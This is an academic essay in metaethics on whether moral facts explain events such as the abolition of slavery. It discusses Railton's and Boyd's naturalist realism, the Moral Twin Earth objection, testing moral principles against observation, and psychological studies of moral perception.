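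Michael Blake (2012) challenges the suggestion that we can expect unjust institutions to fail. Reviewing *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, Cohen's collection of this and other work, he objects that unjust institutions are more durable than Cohen supposes, because people convince themselves that the institutions they benefit from are just. Blake considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, but it persists, and many of the people who lose by it vote against reducing it. He worries that knowing an institution is unjust may give us almost no idea whether it will survive. Leiter has a similar complaint about moral generalisations. Perhaps honesty leads to trust, but people also trust governments that have often lied to them. A realist who replies that honesty leads to trust "other things being equal" ought to say which other things.

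Blake also questions how much of slavery really ended. The United States abolished chattel slavery after the Civil War, but when federal troops left the South, white Southerners brought back many of its worst features under the segregation laws known as Jim Crow. If injustice made slavery unstable, it's puzzling that a system with so much of the same injustice lasted for most of a century. Cohen could answer that Jim Crow was less unjust than slavery, and that it ended too. But if his account is consistent with slavery lasting thousands of years and Jim Crow several decades, it doesn't set a very definite limit on how long injustice can last.

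The economic evidence is more favourable to moral explanation. According to The New York Review of Books, we now know that slavery in the New World was very productive and profitable, not dying for lack of profit as historians once thought, and the historian Seymour Drescher has shown that Britain acted against its own economic interest by abolishing its slave trade. So something other than money moved Parliament. Moral conviction is an obvious candidate, and politics and national pride are others.

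Some theorists expect moral improvement without assuming that anyone perceives moral facts. In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer argues that certain mechanisms consistently drive societies towards moral improvement, and that cultural evolution explains how its modern forms originated. This conflicts with Brown's view of how much abolition depended on chance. It also gives Leiter's side another way to explain a trend towards moral improvement, if there is one.

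### Do people accept moral explanations of social change?

Sturgeon thought most people would accept that moral facts help explain events like these. Lewry and colleagues, two psychologists and a philosopher, tested this in four studies of American adults recruited online.

In the first study, each of 220 participants considered one of four social changes: the abolition of slavery, votes for women, the legalisation of same-sex marriage or the abolition of the death penalty. They rated four explanations of that change from 1 (poor) to 7 (good). The explanations for votes for women were as follows.

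| Type | Why were women given the right to vote? |
|---|---|
| Ethical | It is morally wrong not to allow women to vote |
| Ethical belief | People came to believe that it was morally wrong |
| Non-ethical | The First World War brought more women into men's jobs and gave them a public voice |
| Poor | It became legal for women to vote |

The ethical explanations averaged 3.90, well above the 2.69 for the poor ones but slightly below the scale's point marked "average". The ethical-belief explanations scored about the same as the ethical ones, and the non-ethical explanations scored highest. In the second study, 293 people rated how satisfying they found the explanations, and the results were similar, with 4.31 for the ethical explanations and 2.38 for the poor ones.

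In both studies, participants who believed in moral progress rated ethical explanations higher, as did those who believed in moral truths, on most of the measures. These beliefs did not significantly predict ratings of the ethical-belief explanations. The researchers conclude that people do not treat "because it was wrong" as shorthand for "because people thought it was wrong", and that some of them think of morality as something like a force that pushes history in a certain direction.

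The other two studies tested what people infer about someone who gives an ethical explanation. In the third, 513 participants read about a character who predicted a change, such as a ban on handguns, and said it would happen either because owning handguns is wrong or because of social and economic pressures. Participants thought the character who gave the ethical explanation was more likely to believe in moral progress (3.86 against 3.61 on a five-point scale) and in objective moral truths (3.85 against 3.57). The fourth study, with 328 participants, compared a character who gave an ethical explanation with one who only said that the practice was wrong. Participants rated the first at 4.17 for belief in moral progress and the second at 3.33, so they were responding to the use of a moral claim as an explanation, and not only to the claim.

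These results support Sinclair's point that ordinary moral explanations are not all about beliefs, but they are weaker evidence for anything more ambitious. The statistical models that included participants' views of morality explained only 2 to 10 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The second study also measured belief that morality is more than a product of individuals and cultures, which is close to what philosophers mean by moral realism. This belief did not predict acceptance of ethical explanations. Some participants may also have taken "Why were women given the vote?" as a request for a good reason to give it to them. "Because denying it is wrong" answers that question well even if the wrongness caused nothing.

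The explanation of abolition that participants rated also differed from Sturgeon's. It was that slavery was wrong, which had not changed, whereas his was that slavery had become worse. And an explanation can be false even if many people accept it, as when people blamed plagues on the sins of the victims.

### What would favour injustice over belief in it?

Injustice and belief in injustice usually occur together, so the useful evidence would come from cases in which only one of them is present.

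People sometimes suffer an injustice without thinking of it as one. Brown says that in the ancient Mediterranean, where anyone might be captured and enslaved, people tended to regard slavery as a misfortune. Suppose historians found that slaves who saw their condition this way ran away and rebelled as often as slaves who thought it unjust. Then we wouldn't need belief in injustice to explain resistance. To separate the effects of injustice from those of hardship, we would also want to compare equal burdens that are justly and unjustly distributed. Imagine two provinces that conscript the same number of men by lottery, but in one, officials secretly take bribes to leave out the sons of the rich. If the corrupt province becomes harder to govern before anyone suspects the officials, because poor families are losing all their sons at once, the unfairness is having effects that no belief about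 it could explain. If trouble starts only when the bribery is discovered, belief is at least a necessary part of the explanation.

People can also be moved by a belief in terrible wrongdoing when there has been none, as when early modern Europeans executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. We need to know whether such false beliefs survive closer acquaintance with the facts as well as true ones do. British abolitionists circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, with 454 people packed into its hold, and Clarkson reported that it horrified everyone who saw it. Suppose accurate information about the trade turned people against it whatever their religion, party or income, while equally vivid campaigns against imaginary wrongs collapsed once people could check them. Then the skill of the abolitionists alone could not explain their success, and we would also have to mention what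 the ships were like. Leiter could accept that and still leave out the word "unjust", but he would have to give up the claim that belief in the injustice is enough to explain abolitionism's success.

The most informative evidence would be how opposition to an unjust practice responds when the practice changes. If opposition to slavery rose and fell with the rate of floggings and deaths, people were probably responding to suffering. If it continued when slaves were better fed and less often beaten, people were probably responding to one person owning another. Which result would support the claim that injustice helped to end slavery depends on what made slavery unjust. On Cohen's view, the injustice involved autonomy and dignity as well as material well-being, so if it drove the opposition, better treatment should have reduced that opposition but not ended it. Britain came close to testing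 this. In the years after it abolished the slave trade, reformers tried to make slavery in the Caribbean gentler before they demanded its end, but the planters refused to cooperate in any meaningful way.

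## How could a moral fact produce effects that people notice?

Cohen explained how one injustice could have had effects, but Harman's challenge was about moral facts in general. Peter Railton and Richard Boyd each tried to describe a mechanism by which many moral facts could have effects. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton compared moral learning with the way people find out what is good for them, by trying things and feeling better or worse. In *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), Boyd compared goodness with health, whose parts tend to support one another.

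Railton thinks that a kind of fact must meet two conditions if we are to believe in it because it explains our experience. It must hold whether or not anyone thinks it does (independence), and it must be able to influence what people perceive, think and do (feedback). A glass door meets both, because it is there even if you haven't noticed it, and it stops you when you walk into it.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

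Railton begins with what is good for a person, which is not yet a moral matter. People often want things they would avoid if they knew more, so their wants are a poor guide to what is good for them. For any person A, Railton therefore imagines an improved version, A+, who knows everything about A's body, mind and circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to achieve A's ends. Something is in A's objective interest if A+ would want A to want it, given A's actual situation. This may differ from what A+ wants for himself. For example, A+ has no use for more information, but he may well want A to get some.

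Facts about A's constitution and circumstances make things good for A. A+ takes those facts into account, but A+'s wanting something does not make it good for A. Similarly, a perfectly informed physicist would be exactly as confident that an atom will decay as the physical facts warrant, but her confidence does not affect the atom.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller abroad who feels miserable and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are in his objective interest. Tad, a traveller in the same state, wants clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. Tad recovers, unlike Lonnie, because what he wanted was good for him. Their *beliefs* about what was good for them can't explain the difference, since Lonnie could be completely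 convinced that he needed milk and still feel worse after drinking it.

Lonnie drinks the milk and soon feels much worse. This is a failure signal, an observable effect of an error that could lead someone to notice it. But Lonnie doesn't work out what the error was. Still longing for something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up in a shop window and drinks two bottles. Within a few hours his mood improves, so he buys more, and the next morning he feels much better. On later trips, whenever he is ill, he looks for 7-Up, a local lime soda, or even the sparkling mineral water he used to scorn. In time he comes to want clear drinks when he feels this way and to dislike the thought of milk. His wants have moved closer to his interests, though he may never have heard of dehydration.

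Railton argues that people must have some mechanism of this kind, because creatures whose wants had no connection with their needs would not have survived. He also thinks it is unreliable. Many people never recognise some of their most important interests, and a culture can teach its members to want what harms them. The mechanism can also fail when harm is delayed. A smoker feels better after each cigarette and may not fall ill for thirty years, so he draws the wrong conclusion from his experience.

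### From one traveller to a whole society

Railton gets from Lonnie's good to right and wrong by considering everyone's interests at once. On his account, an arrangement is morally right to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it if one had full information and counted equally the interests of everyone it might affect. This is a kind of consequentialism, the view that rightness depends on outcomes, and he admits that it is controversial.

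A fact about what ought to be so can explain what is so, odd as that may seem. If a roof collapses under heavy snow, a builder may say that the rafters ought to have been two inches by eight, not two by six. This is a good explanation because everyone knows that a roof is meant to stay up, and this one needed the larger rafters to do so. Railton thinks we can explain some revolts in a similar way, by how far a society fell short of counting everyone's interests equally.

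If a society discounts the interests of some group, its members are liable to become discontented, just as Lonnie is when he ignores his need for water. Their discontent may lead to low morale, disobedience or open revolt, and it puts pressure on others to give their interests more weight. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudalism and campaigns for religious freedom, the vote and collective bargaining. The rebels need not be aiming at a fairer society, and many want only to regain some customary right, much as Lonnie bought 7-Up because he was homesick.

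An injustice can affect people who don't believe they are suffering one. Railton imagines a society that everyone in it considers just, although it discounts the interests of certain groups. Morale might fall and the authorities might lose some control before anyone's opinion changed, and these effects would help explain why people later came to think the society unjust.

From what Railton says about when this feedback fails, we can list three conditions for it to work.

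1. The neglected interests belong to beings who can react.
2. The reaction reaches the people who set the rules, and gives them some reason to change them.
3. Nothing masks the reaction, such as fear, upbringing or the belief that change is impossible.

People who have not been born yet cannot riot over a river that we are poisoning now, and young children can cry but can't organise. Railton says that both groups depend on other people who treat their interests as their own, though he says little about how this happens. He describes his moral point of view as impartial but human, so he does not discuss animals. But anyone who thinks that burning a cat is wrong for the cat's sake faces the same problem, because animals can't force a government to change the law.

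Even people who can react may be too weak or scattered for their reaction to make a difference. Labourers on remote farms may be as angry as factory workers but find it much harder to organise a strike. Others keep quiet because they are afraid, or feel no frustration because they have learned to want little. A girl whose family has always told her that school is for boys may not feel that she is missing anything.

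We should therefore expect moral rules to develop earliest where these conditions hold. Railton thinks that prohibitions on violence, theft and promise-breaking fit this prediction, since almost anyone can be a victim of these wrongs and almost anyone can retaliate. He expects progress to be slower and less secure where one side has most of the power, as with slavery, caste and the subordination of women. This seems roughly true, since most societies condemned theft long before they condemned slavery.

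Railton does not claim that societies always improve, and he notes that New World plantation slavery arose late in history and lasted for centuries. He calls his own historical sketches one-sided and simple-minded. Because the feedback can fail for so many reasons, a defender could explain away almost any society's failure to improve. It would be harder to explain away a failure of the prediction about which rules develop first, so that prediction provides better evidence.

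A strong signal can also mislead. White Southerners were discontented enough to go to war in 1861 to protect slavery, but abolition would have removed the extra weight their interests received without giving them less weight than anyone else's. So we cannot infer from unrest alone that a society is neglecting someone. We also need to know what people's interests are and how much weight the society already gives each group's. Lonnie's case is simpler because the person who makes the mistake is the one who feels ill, and Railton agrees that individuals get more direct and reliable feedback than societies do.

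### Boyd's comparison with health

Health has no short definition. It involves strength, energy, sound sleep, resistance to disease and much else, and a healthy person may lack one or two of these. They usually occur together because each helps to sustain the others. Someone who sleeps well, for example, has the energy to exercise, and exercise helps her sleep. Boyd calls such a group of properties a homeostatic cluster, after the processes that keep a body stable. He thinks biological species are clusters of this kind, and that such clusters always have borderline cases that no further research would resolve.

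According to Boyd, moral goodness is a cluster too. It includes the things that satisfy important human needs, which probably include food, medical care, friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. It also includes whatever holds these goods together, such as mutual respect, education, democracy and rules of courtesy. An action, policy or character trait is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens what holds them together. He compares a morally concerned person to a car designer, who must balance economy, comfort and performance but can sometimes find an improvement that allows more of all three.

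If Boyd is right, a loss of goodness could have noticeable effects. Suppose the owners of a mill lengthen the working day to fourteen hours. The workers see less of their friends and children, they become tired and quarrelsome, more of them fall ill, and the clubs and schools they ran for one another close. An inspector could observe all of this. On Boyd's account, the cluster is also social, in that meeting one person's needs tends to help meet other people's.

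Boyd says that observation plays the same part in ethics as in science. He includes observation of oneself, and the sympathy that lets us tell that a friend is lonely. Our ability to recognise such needs isn't surprising, because our ancestors could hardly have lived together without it. He thinks it was much luckier that seventeenth-century chemists guessed that matter consists of tiny particles, a guess true enough for chemistry to build on.

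We learn more about the cluster from what Boyd calls political and social experiments. People could find out how much they need art only once some societies had the leisure to produce it, and what democracy contributes only once there were some democracies, however limited. He adds that people could see how peculiar a wrong slavery was only after these early democracies existed. Brown's evidence that people had been uneasy about slavery for a very long time counts against this, though they may have been uneasy without understanding what was wrong with it.

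These experiments are hard to interpret. Boyd wrote in 1982 that the first socialist societies were beginning to provide data on the value of equality. Many of those societies collapsed within ten years, and people still disagree about whether that counts against equality, central planning or one-party rule. Lenman (2013) raises a deeper problem in *Science, Ethics and Observation*. If we could tell Plato and Aristotle about aeroplanes and modern medicine, they would have to admit that our science had achieved something. But Aristotle would be unimpressed by the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy, and Plato would be appalled. We count these changes as successes because of the moral views we now hold.

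Boyd could reply that Plato might change his mind if he lived in a democracy for a while and saw how well it met people's needs. Boyd also says his theory would be false if human goods turned out not to support one another well enough. For instance, one stable kind of society might have close communities and little personal freedom, another might have looser communities and more freedom, and there might be no way to combine their advantages. He would then give up moral realism as philosophers ordinarily understand it.

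### Moore's open question

If Railton and Boyd are right about how people react when others neglect their interests or damage the things they need, then we can detect those natural properties through their effects. Whether either property is wrongness is a further question. The classic reason for doubting that any natural property could be wrongness is G. E. Moore's open question argument. People can agree that revenge is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good, and Moore thought the same would be true of any other natural description. Harman's reply about water and H2O shows only that goodness *could* be a natural property. A naturalist still has to explain what would make it one natural property rather than another.

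Railton answers that he is proposing new definitions, not reporting what people already mean. Nobody can prove a definition, so the question will always be open in a sense. We should judge his definitions by whether they let us keep using moral words for the purposes that matter to us, and by whether they help to explain anything. Whether they pass the second test depends on the history and psychology we have just looked at.

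The first test is harder to pass. Railton describes a knave who agrees that he is acting unjustly and asks, "But what is that to me?" On Railton's account, the knave need not be making any mistake, since the fact that an act is wrong doesn't give everyone a reason to avoid it. Railton compares morality with logic. A person's beliefs about a forgotten acquaintance may contradict each other even if the person has no good reason to spend a week finding the contradiction. Similarly, an act can be wrong even if the person who does it has no reason to care. Some philosophers would take this view as proof that Railton is no longer talking about morality.

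### Moral Twin Earth

Boyd relies on an account of how words refer rather than a new definition. He thinks a word refers to whatever property regulates its use. Roughly, a property regulates a word's use if its effects on speakers tend, over time, to make what they say with the word true of it. People used "water" for H2O long before anyone knew chemistry, because they were seeing and drinking H2O. Similarly, "good" refers to the cluster of human goods if that cluster has guided what people call good.

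One objection is that people have often used moral words to serve the powerful, as when they spoke of the divine right of kings. Boyd replies that such talk was useful to kings only because talk of rights was usually connected to people's real needs.

Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a more influential objection from a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H2O. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". If one of them says "water is not H2O", she does not contradict us, because she is talking about XYZ.

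On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and whom to blame, but a different property regulates their use of the words. In the version in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, people on Earth tend to approve of whatever produces the most happiness, while Twin Earthlings approve only of what they could will as a universal law. If both heard about Harman's patient in Room 306, whose organs could save five others, the Earthlings would conclude that it is right to cut him up, and the Twin Earthlings would conclude that it is not.

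1. If Boyd's theory is true, "right" on each planet refers to the property that regulates its use there.
2. Different properties regulate its use on the two planets.
3. So the Earthlings and the Twin Earthlings are talking about different properties, and do not contradict each other.
4. But they do seem to disagree about whether it is right to cut up the patient.
5. So Boyd's theory is probably false.

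The contrast with water gives the argument its force. The blog post *moral twin earth* (2011) points out that we do not feel we disagree with people who use "water" for another substance.

A naturalist could deny the second premise. In *Return to Moral Twin Earth*, Merli suggests, among other replies, that the story leaves out too much. If Twin Earthlings are otherwise like us, they need food, friendship and control over their own lives as much as we do. Perhaps the same cluster of goods regulates the word "right" on both planets, and people on one planet are mistaken about the patient. Boyd can say this because his theory allows people to be badly wrong about what they refer to. The reply is less convincing for creatures whose needs are very different from ours.

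According to *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014), other naturalists accept that the moral claims of Earth and Twin Earth don't contradict each other. They can still say that the two sides are in conflict, since a surgeon from Earth and one from Twin Earth could not both get their way with the same patient. But the surgeons would also try to persuade each other that they are mistaken, whereas two drivers in conflict over a parking space usually wouldn't.

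This conclusion would not show that moral facts are unreal. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees with the philosopher Timothy Williamson that both groups could be stating truths that do not depend on anyone's mind, though they would be different truths. That may be enough for moral realism, but it would not help anyone decide whether to operate. Even if Earthlings measured one property and Twin Earthlings the other, their measurements would not show which property should guide the surgeon.

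Janice Dowell rejects the fourth premise as evidence. Muñoz reports in *Moral Language and Moral Discovery* that Dowell thinks our intuition about the case has "no probative value". Intuitions about a word's meaning are evidence when they come from knowing the language, and nobody knows Twin English. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the intuitions against another critic, Jorn Sonderholm. Wisdom (2021), in *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, notes that in nearly thirty years no one had tried to test the argument's central assumption. Dowell is right to be cautious, but people do translate languages they did not grow up with. If visitors to Twin Earth found a word that people used to blame, forbid and decide what to do, they would have good reason to translate it as "wrong", whatever regulated its use.

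Moral words may not work like "water". *Good on Twin Earth* points out that we defer to scientists about what water is but not about what justice is, and proposes that moral words refer to the kinds that matter morally rather than the kinds that matter for causal explanation. People on both planets could then be talking about the same thing. But we would need to know which kinds matter morally, and we can't learn that just by watching for illness or unrest.

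Railton is less exposed to this objection, because he does not rely on a theory about what regulates our use of words. But Twin Earthlings could propose a definition of their own, and feedback might not favour either definition. Suppose a doctor kills a patient, uses his organs to save five others, and is never found out. The dead man cannot protest, and the five are grateful. The killing may have been right if we count everyone's interests equally, and it was wrong by the Twin Earthlings' standard, but people would observe the same things whichever definition were correct. If people learned of the killing, they would be afraid to go to hospital, which would show that it had damaged their interests. Both planets could accept that and still disagree about killings that stay secret.

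Lenman similarly holds that once we have decided which natural property goodness is, it is an empirical question which policies have it. Observation can inform that decision but can't settle it. Boyd seems to have accepted part of this. In a later paper, as Lenman describes it, he separates finding out what "good" refers to from satisfying ourselves that we admire the things it refers to.

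## Can experience confirm or refute a moral claim?

If Lenman is right, observation can inform our choice of a moral theory but cannot settle it. Some philosophers think experience can do more. Perhaps we can test moral principles by their predictions, or simply see that some acts are wrong, or learn from how moral opinion has changed around the world.

### What do moral principles predict?

Newton's law of gravitation is not enough on its own to predict where Venus will be tonight. Yasenchuk (1995), in *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism*, points out that the law is compatible with almost any motion, including that of a bouncing ball, because other forces may be acting too. To deduce Venus's path, an astronomer has to add assumptions, such as that Venus and the sun are in a vacuum and that nothing else is pulling on them. If Venus strays from that path, at least one of her claims is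 false, but she cannot tell by logic alone whether it is the law or one of the assumptions.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem concluded that scientists can test hypotheses only in groups. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's law and gave up the assumption that they knew of all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another planet, found none, and eventually gave up Newton's law.

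People often complain that moral principles predict nothing. Sturgeon replies that this is true only of principles taken one at a time, and that the same is true in physics. He gives this example.

1. An act is wrong if and only if the agent could have done something else that would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain.
2. It is always wrong to kill a human being deliberately.
3. So whenever someone deliberately kills a human being, he could have done something else that would have produced a greater balance of pleasure over pain.

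The conclusion contains no moral words, and it could turn out to be false. Killing Harman's patient in Room 306, for instance, might produce more pleasure than anything else the doctor could do. If so, we would learn only that utilitarianism conflicts with the rule against killing, and Harman never denied that we could find that out. A utilitarian will give up the rule and most other people will give up utilitarianism, but nothing anyone has measured favours either choice.

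Yasenchuk reports Jobe's objection that Sturgeon's procedure would let us test nonsense. Suppose someone claims that the Absolute smiles on anyone who is happy on a Sunday, and that anyone the Absolute smiles on will be happy the next day. Together, these claims imply that anyone who is happy on Sunday will be happy on Monday. If Jones is happy on Sunday but unhappy on Monday, at least one of the claims is false, yet we have learned nothing about the Absolute. Any claim has observable consequences if we may add whatever assumptions we like, such as that if the claim is true, the kettle will boil.

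Yasenchuk answers that physicists use the same procedure, so the example does not reveal a problem specific to ethics. He adds that no test can show that a sentence is true or false rather than meaningless. We can find out whether there is an apple on a table by looking, but only because we already know what the claim means. Both points seem right, but Jobe's example still shows that a claim can have observable consequences so easily that we learn little from the fact that it has them.

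### Can we check the assumptions separately?

Zangwill, whose argument Lenman summarises, accepts that moral judgements have observable consequences when we combine them with other assumptions, but says that so does all manner of garbage. He thinks a serious test needs assumptions we can support without relying on the claim we are testing. The astronomer's assumptions meet this condition, unlike the one about the kettle, because she can search the sky for other bodies without taking a view on Newton's law.

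Such support is hard to find for the rule against killing. A chemist who wants to know whether water expands when it freezes can first identify the liquid in her flask as water by its boiling point. To test the utilitarian principle in the same way, we would need a mark of wrong acts that doesn't involve pleasure. One possible mark is that the act treats a person merely as a means. But the test works only if this mark and lost pleasure always occur together, and Yasenchuk thinks they clearly don't, because using people is often the most effective way to promote happiness. A hedonist who thinks that only lost pleasure makes an act wrong cannot use a second mark, so he cannot test his theory. Yasenchuk knows of no scientific theory about a natural kind, such as water or gold, that has this problem.

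We could instead accept the rule against killing because it still seems right after careful thought. Many people reject utilitarianism because they are more confident of this rule. But they are testing one moral conviction against another, and observation contributes only the facts about pleasure.

Principles about character are easier to test, such as Brink's principle that good people keep their promises even when this requires personal sacrifice. We might decide that Zenobia is good because of how she treats her neighbours, without looking at her record on promises. Suppose she then keeps a promise at some personal sacrifice. According to Yasenchuk, this supports the principle only if her goodness is part of the best explanation of what she did. Perhaps she kept the promise simply because her parents brought her up to keep her word. We therefore cannot answer Harman's challenge by pointing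 to a successful prediction.

### Is unrest evidence of injustice?

Most evidence does not refute a claim outright. It makes the claim more or less probable, and Bayes's theorem tells us by how much. Here is an invented example. Suppose that before looking at how people react to an institution, we think there is a 0.5 chance that it is unjust. Suppose also that the chance of unrest is 0.6 if it is unjust and 0.3 if it is just. If unrest breaks out, the probability that the institution is unjust becomes

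(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67.

In a hypothetical group of a hundred such institutions, fifty are unjust. There is unrest in thirty of the unjust ones and fifteen of the just ones. Observing unrest therefore raises the probability that an institution is unjust from 0.5 to 30/45, or about 0.67, and observing no unrest lowers it to 20/55, or about 0.36. On these numbers, experience can count for or against the claim that an institution is unjust.

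But perhaps people rebel because they *believe* an institution is unjust, and would rebel just as readily if they were mistaken. Koons (2000) takes a similar view of why someone returns a lost wallet in *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?* The person may say he did it because it was right, but Koons thinks his belief that it was right moved him. We can add beliefs to the invented example without changing the earlier numbers.

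| | Number of institutions | Number with unrest |
|---|---|---|
| Unjust, and people think so | 40 | 28 |
| Unjust, but people think it just | 10 | 2 |
| Just, but people think it unjust | 10 | 7 |
| Just, and people think so | 40 | 8 |

In this table, unrest occurs in 70 per cent of the institutions that people think unjust and in 20 per cent of the others, whether or not people are right. Belief therefore screens off injustice from unrest, meaning that once we know what people believe, unrest gives us no further evidence of injustice. Of the fifty institutions that people think unjust, forty are unjust, so the probability of injustice is 0.8. Thirty-five of the fifty have unrest, and twenty-eight of those are unjust, so learning that there has been unrest leaves the probability at 0.8.

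The belief is evidence too, and better evidence than unrest, which only raised the probability to 0.67. This is because I assumed that people are four times as likely to think an institution unjust when it is unjust as when it is not. Harman would ask what entitles us to assume that. If people were equally likely to think an institution unjust whether or not it was, their belief would not be evidence of injustice. Unrest would not be evidence either, as long as it depended only on the belief.

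Unrest could be evidence in its own right if Railton is right that morale falls in an unjust society before anyone thinks it unjust. Unrest would then be more common among the unjust institutions that people accept than among the just ones, but in the table the rate is 20 per cent for both.

Someone also has to decide which institutions are unjust before counting how often they produce unrest. A person who thought serfdom just would sort them differently and get different numbers. And unrest is mostly evidence of how an institution treats people. Koons gives the example of an overseer whose cruelty leads slaves to revolt. A historian who doesn't know what the overseer did can learn something from the revolt. But if she already knows about every beating and what the slaves suffered, the revolt will hardly help her decide whether he was cruel. Unrest is therefore better evidence about whether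 a particular institution is unjust than about what makes institutions unjust.

### Do we see that an act is wrong?

Robert Audi argues in *Moral Perception* (2013) that we can literally perceive that an act is wrong. We can see that a man is angry by seeing his red face and clenched fists, without having to infer his anger from them. Similarly, Audi thinks, we can see that an act is wrong by seeing what makes it wrong, such as a man beating a child. A morally sensitive observer may sense that the beating does not fit the situation, even though wrongness does not have a look, as redness does.

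This gives Audi an answer to Harman's question about how wrongness could affect Jane's eyes. The burning of the cat causes Jane's experience and also makes the act wrong, so the wrongness itself doesn't have to cause anything. Harman could reply that the burning and Jane's moral outlook then fully explain her judgement.

Many philosophers think that when we seem to perceive wrongness, we are only making a quick inference. We see a man beating a child, we already believe that beating children is wrong, and we draw the conclusion too fast to notice. Someone raised to believe that children need beating would see the same blows and not be troubled. But training can also help people perceive what is really there. A radiologist sees a tumour where a patient sees a grey smudge, and we do not conclude that she is projecting her training onto the X-ray.

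We trust the radiologist because a biopsy can show whether she was right. Nothing comparable shows whether Jane was right, so whether she perceived the wrongness or inferred it matters less than one might expect. Harman had already granted that she need not work anything out. Even a quick inference could give her knowledge if her moral outlook is reliable, but judging immediately would not make up for an unreliable one.

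A more modest claim is that moral sensitivity affects what we notice. Suppose a kind nurse walks onto a ward and immediately notices a patient who is in pain but too proud to ask for help. Toribio (2024) distinguishes two accounts of such people. On the first, the nurse's experience represents a moral property, such as the wrongness of leaving him without help. On the second, she attends to the morally relevant features but need not perceive them *as* moral. The second account is easier to accept, but it leaves open how she knows that neglecting the patient is wrong.

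### Are moral words easier to see?

Psychologists have tested whether morality affects perception. Gantman and Van Bavel (2014), in *The moral pop-out effect*, flashed strings of letters on a screen for 40 to 60 milliseconds and asked participants whether each string was a word. Some of the words related to morality, such as "illegal", and others, such as "limited", did not. The researchers matched the two sets for length and frequency. Participants identified the moral words more often. According to Bownds (2014), in *Morality and perception speed*, they could identify moral words after 40 milliseconds but needed 50 for the others.

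Firestone and Scholl (2015), in *Enhanced visual awareness for morality and pajamas?*, argued that the effect came from memory rather than vision. The moral words included "law", "crime", "guilty" and "jail". Reading one of these may make the others easier to recognise, just as reading "doctor" helps people recognise "nurse", whereas the non-moral words, such as "steel", "tired" and "house", had little in common. So Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words for clothing, such as "robe" and "slippers", to which people presumably have no special sensitivity. They showed each word for 50 milliseconds, then covered it with a row of ampersands for 200. Participants identified the clothing words more often than unrelated words, and a second experiment had the same result with words about transport.

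This makes the original result much less impressive, but it doesn't prove that memory explains all of it. Firestone and Scholl did not assign participants at random to moral or clothing words, so we cannot safely compare the two effects. "Kill" and "just" also have less in common than "robe" and "slippers", and may be less likely to bring each other to mind. A word might also be easier to recognise partly because its subject matters to us. Hungry people, for instance, recognise food words more easily.

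People who have just recalled doing something wrong also reportedly judge a room to be darker. *“Top-Down” Effects Where None Should Be Found* argues against the explanation that the room looks darker to them. It compares this explanation to the mistaken belief that the painter El Greco elongated his figures because a defect in his eyes made everything look elongated. His canvas would have looked elongated too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out. Similarly, if guilt made everything look darker, people who matched the room to patches of grey would see the patches as darker too, and their answers would not change. The effect appeared even when people used grey patches, so it cannot have been an effect on how things looked.

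Recordings of brain activity give some support to the idea that people pick out moral matters quickly. In *Automatic detection of moral information*, immoral stimuli produced an early response whether or not they were relevant to the participants' task, but moral ones did not. In *Individual differences in the early recognition of moral information in lexical processing*, moral words produced a larger early response than neutral words only in participants more sensitive to harm. We would expect this if a person's moral outlook affects what she notices.

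Even a real effect on vision would be little evidence about wrongness, because most of these experiments use words. A sixteenth-century inquisitor might well have noticed the word "heresy" more easily than other words, but that would not show that heresy is wrong. To support Audi, an experiment would have to show that people respond to the wrongness of acts and not just to what they have learned to condemn, and the experimenters would first have to know which acts are wrong.

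### Learning from people we trust

The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks experience can bear on moral belief in much more ordinary ways. In *Moral Knowledge by Perception* (2004), she argued that if we have any moral knowledge, we get some of it through perception, the way we get knowledge of our surroundings. In *Moral Knowledge* (2019), she argues that non-moral observations can also confirm or disconfirm moral views.

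Suppose Ana sees nothing wrong with boiling lobsters alive. Her friend Ben, whose moral judgement she trusts more than her own, watches a cook do it and never orders lobster again. This is a plain fact about Ben's behaviour, but it gives Ana some reason to doubt her opinion. Unlike unrest, this sort of evidence can bear on general principles. If Ben stopped believing that animals' pain matters less than people's, Ana would have a reason to reconsider that belief too.

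But Ana needs some reason to trust Ben. We can check a weather forecaster's record by looking out of the window, but McGrath has herself pointed out how hard it is to find a similarly independent check on anyone's moral judgement. Ana can compare Ben's opinions with hers, and she may remember that she has usually come to agree with him after an argument. That gives her some reason to trust him, especially if she changed her mind after thinking it over by herself. It would not persuade a sceptic who thinks that both of them are badly mistaken.

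### Does the spread of liberal values support moral realism?

Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that the worldwide history of moral opinion is empirical evidence that people have some access to moral truth. He nevertheless thinks that we know moral truths by reason, as we know mathematical ones, and finds it unlikely that we learn them by observation.

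Huemer's evidence is that societies have become more liberal. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects each person's dignity, and opposes needless violence and coercion. Europe's annual murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people around 1300 to about 3 today. In 1804 the Vice President of the United States killed a former Treasury Secretary in a duel over disparaging remarks, which would be unthinkable now. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half are today. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, and most people no longer admire conquerors or approve of torturing suspects.

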